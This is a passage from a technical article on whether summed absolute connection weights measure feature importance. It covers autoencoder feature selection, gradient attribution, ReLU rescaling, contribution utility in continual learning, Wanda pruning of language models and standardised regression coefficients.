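The autoencoder was trained without class labels, yet the score found the inputs that predict the class, probably because of how Madelon was built. The 20 informative inputs all derive from the same five numbers, so each helps to reconstruct the other 19, whereas a noise input helps to reconstruct only itself. The sparse network's settings allow only about 19,500 of the 500,000 possible connections from the inputs to the hidden layer, and connections that help to reconstruct 20 outputs at once are more likely to grow and survive. If this explanation is right, the score found a group of related inputs, which in Madelon happens to be the group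 that predicts the class. If the class depended instead on a single input unrelated to all the others, the autoencoder would be no more likely to give that input large weights than to give them to a noise input.

The dense autoencoder scored 53.5% on Madelon, barely above guessing, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points. Atashgahi and colleagues suspect that its many connections let it learn every input, including noise. This seems plausible, since autoencoders are trained to reproduce all their inputs and a dense network has the capacity to reproduce the noise too. Large weights on noise inputs would then correctly reflect what the network does, and the problem would be the task it was trained on.

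A later result supports this reading. *Unveiling the Power of Sparse Neural Networks for Feature Selection* (Atashgahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the summed score to networks trained with weight decay to predict the class. On Madelon, inputs from the dense network gave 84.4% accuracy and inputs from the sparse one 78.4%, reversing the order found in QuickSelection. Passing noise along doesn't help a network classify, so training no longer pushed the dense network to do it. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the final classifier and the number of selected inputs. The later one selected 100, of which at least 80 must have been noise, so its lower accuracies don't show that the ranking had become worse.

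### Weights against gradients

The main purpose of the 2024 study was to compare the summed score with attribution, a measure built on derivatives. For each input, Atashgahi and colleagues took the derivative of every output $f_c$ with respect to that input, averaged its size over the $m$ training cases, and added up the results for all classes:

$$A_i = \sum_c \frac{1}{m}\sum_{n=1}^{m}\left|\frac{\partial f_c(x^{(n)})}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

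Attribution runs the data through the whole network, so it accounts for cancelling paths, later layers and inactive units, all of which the summed score misses. One would therefore expect attribution to be much better at finding the features known to matter.

The comparison covered 18 data sets, most of them real. The networks had standardised inputs and two hidden layers, of 1,000 and 100 ReLU units. After ranking the inputs, the researchers trained a support vector machine (a classifier that isn't a neural network) on the top 100. For the main results, they trained the sparse networks with SET, the training procedure that QuickSelection uses. The inputs chosen by attribution gave higher average accuracy on 12 data sets, and those chosen by summed weights did so on the other 6. The researchers concluded that attribution is generally better.

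The margins are mostly too small to support much of a conclusion. On 15 of the 18 data sets, the gap did not exceed the larger of the two standard deviations. The exceptions were MNIST, where attribution led by 0.2 points, and two collections of face photographs, ORL and Yale, where the summed weights led by 2.8 and 8.8 points. Attribution's wins were also smaller than its losses, and the summed weights led by about 0.8 points on average across all 18 data sets. Yale accounts for more than half of that lead, but it has only 165 pictures, a fifth of which served as the test set. The difference there between 74.55% for the weights and 65.76% for attribution amounts to about three photographs.

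A more serious complication is that, for both measures, the researchers added up the values from all rounds of training instead of using only the finished network. They did this because it improved the results, and it is reasonable for selecting inputs, but the summed score is usually defined for a single trained network. An appendix gives results using only the last training step, and there the order reverses, with the weights ahead on 14 data sets and attribution ahead on 4. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a few of the data sets.

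| Data set | Weights, all rounds | Attribution, all rounds | Weights, last step | Attribution, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.02 | 96.24 | 95.97 | 96.06 |
| RELATHE (text) | 80.77 | 82.10 | 80.10 | 78.74 |
| CLL (gene expression) | 76.09 | 78.26 | 77.39 | 71.30 |
| Carcinom (gene expression) | 89.14 | 83.43 | 84.86 | 73.14 |
| Yale | 74.55 | 65.76 | 71.82 | 61.82 |
| Madelon | 78.40 | 76.63 | 78.13 | 76.40 |
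| Wins out of 18 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 4 |

Attribution loses ten points on Carcinom when it uses only the last training step, while the weights lose four. This is possibly because a weight is the sum of all its training updates, so it already reflects earlier steps, whereas a derivative depends only on the network's current state and can change a good deal from one step to the next.

In dense networks, neither attribution nor summed absolute weights is clearly better. When scores are added up over training, attribution does better on nine data sets and the weights on eight, with one tie. Attribution does better on the text data sets in both dense and sparse networks, and the weights mostly do better on photographs of objects and faces.

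Atashgahi and colleagues also tested the score on simulated data with 200 inputs, 100 informative and 100 noise, and counted how many of the informative inputs each method placed in its top 100. With 1,000 or 10,000 cases, ranking by summed weights identified more of them than attribution did, in both dense and sparse networks. This is more direct evidence for the score than the accuracy figures are, although a single artificial data set is weak support for a general claim.

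Methods designed to select inputs can do much better than either measure. LassoNet drops inputs from the network during training, which takes much more computation. On the lymphoma data, its selection gave 90.0% accuracy, compared with 70.5% for the weights and 66.0% for attribution. But on MNIST it reached only 86.8%, about nine points below both measures.

Another comparison suggests that a good result on images can be weak evidence for the score. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) chooses inputs by solving an optimisation problem based on a trained network, and compares this method with selection by input weights in the same network, selection from the data alone, and random choice. Selection by weights performed decently across the two data sets, but in one set of results it came third of the four, behind random choice. Neighbouring pixels tend to carry similar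 information, so a hundred random pixels spread over the picture may help a classifier more than a hundred high-scoring pixels clustered in the middle.

### Accuracy on selected inputs is not model reliance

For most of the figures above, researchers trained a network, ranked its inputs, and then trained a new classifier on the top inputs. *Supervised Feature Selection with Neuron Evolution in Sparse Neural Networks* (2023) uses a support vector machine as the new classifier because some of the competing selection methods don't use neural networks, and a neural classifier might favour those that do. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that the accuracy is measured on a model that has none of the weights the score sums.

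Accuracy on selected inputs therefore measures how useful the inputs are for prediction as a group. It doesn't measure how much the original model relies on them, so a ranking that is wrong about the model can score well, and a correct one can score badly. For example, the household from the first section, which predicts its gas use from the outdoor temperature, might hang a second, identical thermometer next to the first. If the trained network uses only the first thermometer, a ranking that puts the second one on top is wrong about the network. But a new model trained on the second thermometer would predict just as well, so the wrong ranking would score as high as the correct one. If the network instead relies on a column of noise that happened to fit its training cases, a ranking that puts this column first describes the network correctly, but a new model trained on the column would predict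 badly.

The removal experiment on Madelon has the same limitation, because it involved training new decision trees after every removal. It shows that the score found informative inputs, but not how much the autoencoder relied on each of them.

Measuring a network's reliance on an input means disturbing that input while keeping the network unchanged. *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* (2007) does this for ecological models by randomising their inputs, and checks the method on simulated data. Correlating each input's summed score with the resulting loss of predictive ability would directly test whether the score tracks reliance. The nearest evidence so far is the pruning experiment on modular addition from the first section, where the size of outgoing weights was a poor guide to which hidden units the network needed.

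### Different rankings from different training runs

A network starts from random weights, so training it twice on the same data gives two different sets of weights and possibly two different rankings of the features. Costa's (2021) doctoral thesis on selecting variables by their connection weights, *Uso e estabilidade de seletores de variáveis baseados nos pesos de conexão*, observes that most studies using these methods rely on a single trained network. Readers of those studies can't tell whether a second network would have ranked the features the same way.

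In *Evaluation of feature selection methods based on artificial neural network weights*, Luíza da Costa, Dias de Lima and Barbosa (2021) used a voting procedure to assess how stable the rankings are when only the starting weights change. Garson's algorithm, the connection-weight method and Yoon's method were the more stable methods on artificial data, but their stability fell considerably on real data. This is a reason for caution about the 2004 simulation, since a method that ranks variables consistently in artificial data may not do so in the data ecologists collect.

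Overlap between inputs probably explains part of the drop. Real data sets contain many inputs that nearly duplicate each other, such as neighbouring pixels or genes that switch on together, while simulations often draw their inputs independently. If the weights on the two identical thermometers from earlier must add up to 2, one training run might give them weights of 1.9 and 0.1, and another 0.3 and 1.7. The two models make the same predictions but rank the thermometers in opposite orders.

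In the QuickSelection results on MNIST, the score was much less stable with a dense autoencoder than with a sparse one. Over five runs, the pixels selected using the dense autoencoder gave an average accuracy of 68.8% with a standard deviation of 28.7 points, so the score must have selected useful pixels in some runs and nearly useless ones in others. With the sparse autoencoder, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. A single training run of the dense network could therefore have made the score look either effective or nearly useless.

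Averaging the scores over several networks reduces the effect of chance. In the thermometer example the averages are 1.1 and 0.9, which correctly suggests that the two are interchangeable. But averaging requires several training runs instead of one, and the method's main attraction is that it takes almost no computation.

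## What goes wrong when the score ignores how active a feature is?

A feature contributes its activation times its weight to the next layer, but the summed absolute weight score includes only the weights. Two units are enough to show how much the contribution and the score can differ.

| Unit | Score | Mean size of activation | Mean contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |

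The score of A is ten times that of B, but the next layer receives twenty times as much from B.

On a single case, unit $i$ with activation $h_i$ sends $h_iw_{ij}$ to unit $j$. The sizes of everything it sends add up to $\sum_j|h_iw_{ij}| = |h_i|s_i$, and the average over cases is the unit's mean contribution:

$$q_i = s_i\,\operatorname{avg}|h_i|.$$

Ablating the unit changes its activation by $-h_i$, so $q_i$ is also the average total change this causes in the next layer's summed inputs. The score compares the effects of changing each unit's activation by the same amount. A's score is correct in that sense, since raising A's activation by 1 would change the next layer's summed inputs by a total of 5. But A's activation averages 0.01, so a rise of 1 may never occur in the data.

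*Visual Neural Decomposition to Explain Multivariate Data Sets* (Knittel, Lalama and colleagues, 2020) builds this correction into a tool for data analysts. They scale every input to between 0 and 1, then rank the inputs of each hidden unit. For an input with a positive weight, they multiply the weight by the input's average value over the cases in which the hidden unit contributes to a high prediction. They reason that a high weight matters less if the input is usually close to zero.

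### Rescaling a ReLU unit

For ReLU units, one can change the score at will without changing anything the network does. Take a unit with bias $b$, incoming weights $u_k$ and activation

$$h = \max\Big(b + \sum_k u_kx_k,\ 0\Big).$$

Choose any positive number $c$. Multiply $b$ and every $u_k$ by $c$, and divide every outgoing weight $w_j$ by $c$. The summed input is now $c$ times as large, and because $\max(ca, 0) = c\max(a, 0)$ for positive $c$, so is the activation. Each contribution becomes

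$$(ch)\cdot\frac{w_j}{c} = hw_j,$$

which is what it was before. The next layer receives the same numbers on every possible input, so the network computes the same function. The score, however, has changed from $s$ to $s/c$. The mean size of the activation has grown by the factor $c$, and their product $q$ has stayed the same.

Applying this to unit A with $c = 200$ raises its mean activation to 2 and lowers its score to 0.025. A and B are now equally active, and the score ranks B first. Setting $c$ to each unit's own score would give every unit a score of 1, and other choices of $c$ could produce any other ranking. All these versions of the network give the same output for every input.

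Ranking units by activation variance alone is as arbitrary as ranking them by weights, because both rankings can change when units are rescaled without changing the network's output. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that multiplying a ReLU unit's activation by $c > 0$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ multiplies the variance of the activation by $c^2$, but doesn't change the product of that variance and the sum of the squared outgoing weights.

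Training with weight decay can remove much of this freedom. Write $P$ for the sum of a unit's squared incoming weights, bias included, and $R$ for the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Weight decay penalises the rescaled unit in proportion to $c^2P + R/c^2$, which is smallest when the two terms are equal, so after long training each unit settles at a particular scale. This fits the theorem of Boix-Adsera and colleagues, in which the squared outgoing weights of a fully trained network match the estimated increase in loss from removing the unit. Without weight decay, the training objective is the same at every scale, and the final scores depend partly on the random starting weights.

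Another remedy is to use the products of weights along whole paths through the network. Rescaling a unit multiplies its incoming weights by $c$ and its outgoing weights by $1/c$, so these products stay the same. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) bases a pruning method on this and tests it on ResNet-18, an image classifier. Someone could make ordinary magnitude pruning delete the wrong weights by rescaling the network first, but rescaling wouldn't change which weights this method deletes. The method doesn't measure how active the units are on real data, though.

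### Contribution utility in continual backpropagation

In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) use the mean contribution to decide which hidden units to replace during training. They study networks that gradually lose the ability to learn as they train on one task after another. On a sequence of 2,000 tasks, each of which required distinguishing two classes of images, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the level of a linear network. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly replaces a small fraction of the least useful hidden units. Each new unit starts with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't disturb what the network already computes.

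To find the least useful units, the program keeps a running average for each one, the contribution utility:

$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\,u_i + (1-\eta)\,|h_i|\sum_j|w_{ij}|.$$

The decay rate $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\eta = 0.99$, the latest case counts for 1% of the average and older cases count for less and less. If the weights change slowly, $u_i$ is close to $q_i$ over recent cases. Dohare and colleagues reason that larger contributions from other units can outweigh a small one, so the unit that sends it is of little use to the next layer. A new unit starts with a utility of zero, so the program protects it from replacement for a fixed number of updates.

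They make two corrections. One replaces $|h_i|$ with $|h_i - \hat f_i|$, where $\hat f_i$ is a running average of the unit's activation. A unit's average contribution is a constant, which the receiving unit's bias can supply instead. If unit B's activation alternates between 1.9 and 2.1, its average is 2 and its typical deviation is 0.1, so its utility falls from 1.0 to 0.05. When the program removes a unit, it adds the average contribution $\hat f_iw_{ij}$ to the bias of each receiving unit, which reduces the effect of the removal.

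The other correction divides by the incoming weights. The quantity that enters the final running average is

$$y_i = \frac{|h_i - \hat f_i|\,\sum_j|w_{ij}|}{\sum_k|u_{ki}|},$$

where $u_{ki}$ is the weight from unit $k$ in the previous layer. The purpose is to favour units that can still adapt quickly. Adam, a common training method, limits how far a weight can move in one update, so the same step changes a small weight by a larger proportion.

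This division makes the utility depend on scale again. Rescaling a ReLU unit by $c$ leaves the numerator unchanged and multiplies the denominator by $c$, so two units that do the same job can have different utilities. That is defensible here, because the speed of learning depends on the size of the weights. But it makes $y_i$ a poor measure of how much the current network relies on a unit, and the formula would suit that purpose better without the denominator.

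Dohare and colleagues report that continual backpropagation appears to keep a network able to learn indefinitely. This result supports the whole procedure, including its regular addition of new random units, more than it supports the utility formula.

Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, change the formula for a simulated four-legged robot that has to keep walking after a leg fails or the floor becomes slippery. Their networks use tanh units, whose S-shaped curve runs from −1 to 1. They replace $|h_i|$ with $1 - h_i^2$:

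$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\,u_i + (1-\eta)\,(1-h_i^2)\sum_j|w_{ij}|.$$

The new factor is the slope of the tanh curve. A unit with an activation of 0.99 has a factor of 0.02 because it is on the flat end of the curve, where changes to its incoming weights have almost no effect. A unit with an activation of 0.1 has a factor of 0.99. If the two units have equal outgoing weights, the original formula would replace the unit at 0.1, while the new one would replace the unit at 0.99. Vitchutripop and colleagues want to keep units that have more potential to change, which makes sense for a robot that must adapt.

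Despite the name, the result no longer measures contribution. A unit whose activation is always zero sends nothing to the next layer but still gets the largest possible factor. The walking experiments include only one version with continual backpropagation, so we can't tell from them whether the new factor works better than the old one.

### The smaller-norm assumption in image networks

Much of the work on pruning has assumed that small weights matter little. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*, trace this assumption to regression. It often holds there when the variables are on a common scale, but hidden units may not be.

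They give two examples of how the assumption fails. The first is a deep linear network trained with a penalty on the weights of every second layer. Shrinking the penalised layers and enlarging the others by the same factor can make the penalty as small as one likes without changing the network's predictions or setting any weight to zero. The second is batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each channel (the convolutional counterpart of a unit) to a standard mean and spread. Multiplying all the weights that enter a channel by 10 then has no effect on its output, because the normalisation divides the 10 out.

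Ye and colleagues instead penalise the scale factor $\gamma$ by which the network multiplies each channel after normalising it. They argue that the size of $\gamma$ is comparable across channels because it always multiplies a value with a standard spread. They removed channels whose $\gamma$ had reached zero and then trained the smaller network further. In a small image classifier, this cut the parameters from 1,986,760 to 309,655, and accuracy rose from 89.0% to 89.5%. In the much larger ResNet-101, it cut them from 44.7 million to 17.3 million, and the error rate rose from 23.6% to 25.4%.

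These are good results for the method, but $\gamma$ captures only half of the product. It measures how much a channel varies and omits the weights that leave it. If the next layer's weights on a channel are tiny, the channel has little effect even when $\gamma$ is large. The method probably works because the penalty acts throughout training, which leaves time for useful features to move into the channels that remain.

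### Magnitude pruning against Wanda

Language models provide a cleaner test, since researchers can prune them without any further training. Magnitude pruning deletes the individual weights with the smallest absolute values. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, propose a method called Wanda, which multiplies each weight by the activity of the unit it leaves:

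$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}|\,\lVert h_i\rVert_2, \qquad \lVert h_i\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_n \big(h_i^{(n)}\big)^2}.$$

The sum runs over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a small sample of text, the calibration data. Deleting $w_{ij}$ changes the summed input of unit $j$ by $-w_{ij}h_i$ on each token. Squaring these changes, adding them up and taking the root gives $S_{ij}$, so the formula measures how much deleting one weight changes the input of unit $j$ over the whole sample. Adding $S_{ij}$ over all receiving units gives $s_i\lVert h_i\rVert_2$, the summed score times the activity of unit $i$. This differs from the mean contribution only in how it averages and in a constant factor.

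The correction should matter a lot in language models. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models above roughly 6 billion parameters have a few hidden features about 100 times larger than the rest, and that setting these features to zero badly damages the model. A weight of 0.01 on such a feature contributes as much as a weight of 1 on an ordinary one, but magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight first.

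The table gives perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text. A perplexity of 6 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among six equally likely words. SparseGPT is a slower method that also accounts for correlations between inputs and adjusts the remaining weights.

| Model | Weights removed | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 50% | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.26 | 7.22 |
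| LLaMA-65B | 50% | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| Pythia-12B | 10% | 8.59 | 127.76 | 8.59 | 8.59 |
| OPT-13B | 20% | 10.13 | about 9,000 | 10.07 | 10.10 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 50% | 11.37 | about 2,000,000 | 13.55 | 13.96 |
| LLaMA-7B | 80% | 5.68 | about 100,000 | about 5,000 | about 200 |

Removing a fifth of OPT-13B's weights by magnitude destroys the model, whereas removing the same share with Wanda does no measurable harm. Wanda's formula also beat magnitude in image classifiers, mainly when Sun and colleagues removed 70% or more of the weights.

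Part of the gain comes from a second difference between the methods. Magnitude pruning usually compares all the weights in a layer with each other, but Wanda compares only weights that enter the same unit and deletes an equal share from each group. Sun and colleagues separated the two effects on LLaMA-7B, again removing half of the weights:

| Formula | Compared across the layer | Among weights entering the same unit | Among weights leaving the same unit |
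|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 17.29 | 13.41 | 8.86 |
| Wanda | 7.95 | 7.26 | 8.86 |

Most of the improvement comes from including the activations, which lowers perplexity from 17.29 to 7.95 with no change of grouping. The last column compares only weights leaving the same unit. These all multiply the same activation, so it can't affect their order, and the two formulas delete the same weights. Magnitude pruning does far better with this grouping, even though it forces important and unimportant units to lose equal shares of their weights. Weight sizes are thus a fairly good guide to which of a unit's weights matter, but a bad guide for comparing units, as the summed score does, because that comparison also depends on the activations.

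### Later evidence on language models

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) trains sparse autoencoders on models before and after pruning and counts how many of the original features still have a close match. With 30% of the weights removed from Gemma 2, 79.4% of the features survived under Wanda and 21.3% under magnitude pruning. The gap was smaller in Gemma 3, where 66.9% survived under Wanda and 52.1% under magnitude pruning. With 60% of Gemma 3's weights removed, only 17.3% of the features survived under Wanda and 1.2% under magnitude pruning, so Wanda delays the loss of features but doesn't prevent it.

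The evidence so far concerns single weights, but the summed score ranks whole units, and the evidence for those is less encouraging. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) applies Wanda's criterion to entire channels and attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words) and finds that deleting them does much more damage than deleting scattered weights. This is partly because deleting a whole channel removes everything it sends, and partly because the experiment did not repair the model afterwards. Sun and colleagues also removed whole units of LLaMA-7B, using only activation statistics to choose them. Deleting the 10% with the lowest mean squared activation raised perplexity from 5.68 to 16.43, and deleting 20% raised it to 98.13.

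Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, compare importance measures directly with ablation. They define a weight's true utility as the rise in error when they set it to zero. In a small ReLU network, the ranking by weight size correlated only weakly with the ranking by true utility, and the correlation shrank as training continued. An estimate based on first derivatives matched the true ranking more closely, and one that added second derivatives matched it best.

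Apart from its sign, the first-derivative estimate is the contribution (weight times activation) multiplied by the sensitivity of the error to the next unit's input. Summing this estimate over a unit's outgoing weights and averaging over cases gives the estimated change in error from removing the unit, as used in the theorem of Boix-Adsera and colleagues. Weight size leaves out both the activation and the sensitivity.

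In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) ran a similar comparison on the filters of an image network, using 100 pictures. Activation alone had a correlation of 0.07 with the drop in the network's score after ablation, compared with 0.92 for activation times gradient. They warn that this test favors activation times gradient, because removing one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient. Even so, the correlation of 0.07 is strong evidence that a measure of importance needs the weights as well as activity.

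### Constant, rare and overlapping contributions

A unit can have a large mean contribution and carry no information. Suppose unit B's activation is 2 on every case and its only outgoing weight is 0.5. B then always adds 1.0 to the receiving unit, exactly as a bias would. Deleting B and adding 1.0 to the receiving unit's bias leaves the network's function unchanged. Ye and colleagues do this with their constant channels, and the replacement is exact unless the convolution pads the image's edges.

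Whether B counts as important then depends on the kind of ablation. Setting B to zero could do great damage, while holding it at its average does none. Dohare and colleagues' mean-corrected utility matches the second kind and gives B a value of zero. It is the better choice for finding which units carry information about the input, provided that one restores the average after removing a unit.

Rare features cause the opposite error. Suppose two features have a score of 5. One has an activation of 10 on one token in 10,000 and zero on the rest, while the other always has an activation of 0.1.

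| Activity measured by | Rare feature | Steady feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mean size | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Root mean square | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest value | 50 | 0.5 |

Each entry is the score times the activity. Depending on the measure, the rare feature ranks far below the steady one, level with it, or far above it. Wanda's formula corresponds to the middle row. Sun and colleagues found that pruning with it tended to work better than pruning with the alternatives, but they measured average performance on ordinary text, which hardly depends on rare features.

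Knittel and colleagues describe a real case from chip testing, where engineers want to know what causes high timing errors. One hidden unit has an outgoing weight of 8.871 and an average activation of 0.002, so its mean contribution is about 0.02. But the target runs from 0 to 1, and an activation of only 0.11 would add about 1 to the prediction. Engineers looking for a rare fault would want this unit ranked near the top.

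The choice of data matters for the same reason. A feature that never becomes active in the calibration text gets a value of zero under every measure in the table. The usual test, perplexity, can't detect the loss of an ability that isn't needed to predict the evaluation text. Wanda seems robust by this test, since the perplexity of the pruned LLaMA-7B stayed below 7.7 with one sequence of calibration text instead of 128. *F-WANDA* (2026), which adds gradient information to Wanda, acknowledges that all its calibration data came from one collection of web text and that earlier work found pruning results sensitive to this choice. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, a later paper on continual backpropagation, notes a similar limit over time. The utility is based only on current data, so the program may discard a unit that was needed for an earlier task.

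Contributions from different units can also cancel or add up. If someone deletes the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ into the same unit, the squared change in its summed input, added up over tokens, is

$$w_1^2\lVert h_1\rVert_2^2 + w_2^2\lVert h_2\rVert_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\sum_n h_1^{(n)}h_2^{(n)}.$$

Wanda's formula contains the first two terms but omits the third, which depends on how strongly the two units are active together. The omission does little harm when the deleted contributions are small and unrelated. But a hundred contributions of 0.05 that always have the same sign add up to 5, and ranking them one at a time does not account for this. This is probably one reason Wanda performed so much worse than SparseGPT when both removed 80% of LLaMA-7B's weights. SparseGPT uses the third term and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

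Later methods use information from more than one layer of weights. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) describes Wanda++, which adds gradients computed over a whole block of layers and improves perplexity by up to 32% over Wanda. In *QK-Wanda*, Ilin and Richtárik (2026) consider attention, where the model multiplies two sets of activations, called queries and keys. A weight on the query side has little effect if the corresponding key values are small, so they score the two sides together. Across 15 models, with half of the query and key weights removed, this reduced the error in the query-key products by an average of 60% compared with Wanda. The effect on performance varied much more from model to model. With 80% removed, Llama 2 70B gained 5.94 percentage points of average accuracy, but other models did not all benefit as consistently. Ilin and Richtárik conclude that the error in one part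 of a network is a limited guide to the quality of the whole.

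## Can the size of a regression coefficient be read as importance?

In a regression with one output, the summed absolute weight score is the absolute value of the coefficient, and there are no hidden layers where paths can cancel. Even so, statisticians and social scientists have argued since at least the early 1960s about whether a larger coefficient means a more important input, and most of their objections also apply to networks.

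### Units

Measuring a length in millimetres instead of metres divides its coefficient by 1,000 and changes nothing else. In *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, Gelman (2007) reports a regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on their height. The coefficient is 0.024 with height in inches, 0.00096 in millimetres and 1,549 in miles. All three versions make the same predictions, so a ranking by raw coefficients could put height near the top or near the bottom depending on the unit. This problem does not arise when the inputs share a unit, as the pixels of a picture do.

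The usual remedy is to standardise each input by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation $s_x$. The coefficient $b$ then becomes $b\,s_x$, the change in the prediction when the input rises by one standard deviation. Williams (2022), in *Standardized Coefficients in Logistic Regression*, works through a logistic regression that predicts which of 32 students will get an A.

| Input | Coefficient | Standard deviation | Standardised coefficient |
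|---|---|---|---|
| Grade point average | 2.826 | 0.467 | 1.319 |
| Economics test score | 0.095 | 3.902 | 0.371 |
| New teaching method (yes or no) | 2.379 | 0.504 | 1.199 |

The raw coefficient of the grade average is about 30 times that of the test score. Much of that gap comes from the units, because one grade point is a much bigger difference between students than one test point. Standardising the coefficients reduces the ratio to 3.6.

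A change of one standard deviation is hard to interpret for the teaching method, because a student either had it or didn't, and one standard deviation is only about half the distance from no to yes. Gelman therefore divides numeric inputs by two standard deviations and leaves yes-or-no inputs alone, so that each coefficient compares a low value with a high one. In his regression of party identification on 989 American voters, the raw coefficient is −0.98 for being black and 0.49 for the parents' party. After rescaling, they are −0.98 and 1.66, so the parents' party now has the larger coefficient in absolute value.

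The coefficient of income in the same regression changes sign, from −0.43 to 0.41, when the averages are subtracted from the inputs. This model includes the product of income and political ideology, so the effect of income depends on ideology, and the coefficient of income alone applies to a person whose ideology is zero. No one has that value, because the ideology scale runs from 1 to 7. Subtracting the averages moves the zero point to a typical voter, for whom a higher income goes with a more Republican identification. In a model with products of inputs, a coefficient can't be interpreted without knowing where zero is on the inputs' scales.

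### What standardising adds

A standardised coefficient doesn't depend on the input's units, but it does depend on how much the input varies in the sample. *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations* (Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui, 1986) brought this criticism to epidemiology, where researchers want to compare an exposure's effect across groups of people.

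*The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* (Goldstein-Greenwood, 2023, University of Virginia Library) uses simulated data to demonstrate the problem. Each simulation has two populations and an outcome $y$ that depends on $x$ and one other input. The table gives the values that follow from the simulation settings.

| Simulation | Population | True coefficient of $x$ | Standard deviation of $x$ | Standardised coefficient |
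|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same effect | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Same effect | 2 | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| Different effects | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Different effects | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

In the first simulation, $x$ has the same effect in both populations, but standardising makes it look almost twice as strong in population 2. In the other simulation, the effect is twice as large in population 2, but standardising makes it look smaller. More data doesn't help, because the calculation gives the wrong comparison even with the true values.

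Study design can create such differences in spread. Goldstein-Greenwood cites a 1991 paper by Greenland and others on two studies of cholesterol and heart disease. One included only people aged 40 to 59, while most people in the other were 60 to 75. Cholesterol is related to age, so its spread probably differed too, and standardising would make the two coefficients harder to compare.

Many programs also divide by the standard deviation of the outcome. Within one regression this doesn't affect the order of the coefficients, since they all have the same divisor. But it makes comparisons between populations worse, because a change in the spread of one input alters the standardised coefficients of the others, as *Structural Coefficients in Recursive Models/Evils of Standardization* explains. In the simulation where $x$ has the same effect, the other input has a coefficient of 2 and a standard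 deviation of 7 in both populations, yet its fully standardised coefficient is 0.81 in the first and 0.61 in the second.

Even within one data set, the order of the inputs can depend on how one measures spread. *Alternative Standardizations of Regression Coefficients* scales the same regression in two ways. With standard deviations, OUTRATIO has a larger coefficient in absolute value than POP (0.584 against 0.570). With the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values, POP has the larger one (0.531 against 0.501). The two inputs are too close to rank, but a table sorted by standardised coefficient would still put one above the other.

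Bring raised a subtler objection in 1994. A coefficient describes a change in one input while the others stay fixed, but the standard deviation describes how much the input varies while the others vary too. If the household from the first section hangs up a second thermometer, the two readings always rise and fall together. Raising one by a full standard deviation while holding the other still describes a day that never happens. Hess, in *Which variables have the biggest effect?*, derives the correction. Let $R_1^2$ be the share of the variance of $x_1$ that the other inputs predict, $N$ the number of cases and $K$ the number of coefficients. The corrected coefficient is

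$$\hat b_1 = b_1s_1\sqrt{\frac{(1-R_1^2)(N-1)}{N-K+1}}.$$

If the other inputs predict 99% of the variance of $x_1$, the correction shrinks its standardised coefficient to about a tenth of its size. Hess also shows that the corrected coefficient $\hat b_1$ is the t-statistic (the coefficient divided by its standard error) times a number that is the same for every input. Ranking inputs by the corrected coefficient therefore gives the same order as ranking them by their t-statistics.

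Gelman concedes that standardising does not solve the problem of comparing the importance of inputs, but he defends it on practical grounds. People will compare the coefficients in a table whatever statisticians advise, and without standardising, those coefficients usually depend on whatever units the data file happened to use. The case is stronger when the inputs have no natural unit. Think Lab's *Computing standardized logistic regression coefficients* (2016) records how Himmelstein and Lizee chose a method for a project on finding new uses for existing drugs. Their inputs summarised paths through a network of biomedical data, so a one-unit change had no clear meaning.

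I̶t seems reasonable to separate two purposes here.

A standardised coefficient measures how much an input's ordinary variation moves the predictions in one data set. It is the regression counterpart of the mean-corrected contribution that Dohare and colleagues use for hidden units. Standardised coefficients are suitable for ranking the inputs of one model on one sample, but the raw coefficient is better for comparing the same input across samples.

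### Correlated inputs and penalties

Suppose that $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, like the second thermometer, and that $y = 2x_1$. Any two weights that add up to 2 predict $y$ perfectly.

| Weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (5, −3) | 8 | 34 |

In the first row $x_2$ looks useless, in the second the two inputs look equally important, and in the third each looks more important than the whole relationship.

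With gradient descent, the starting weights determine which of these rows training reaches. The two inputs are identical, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between the weights stays fixed. Training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), from (1, −1) at (2, 0), and from (4, −4) at (5, −3).

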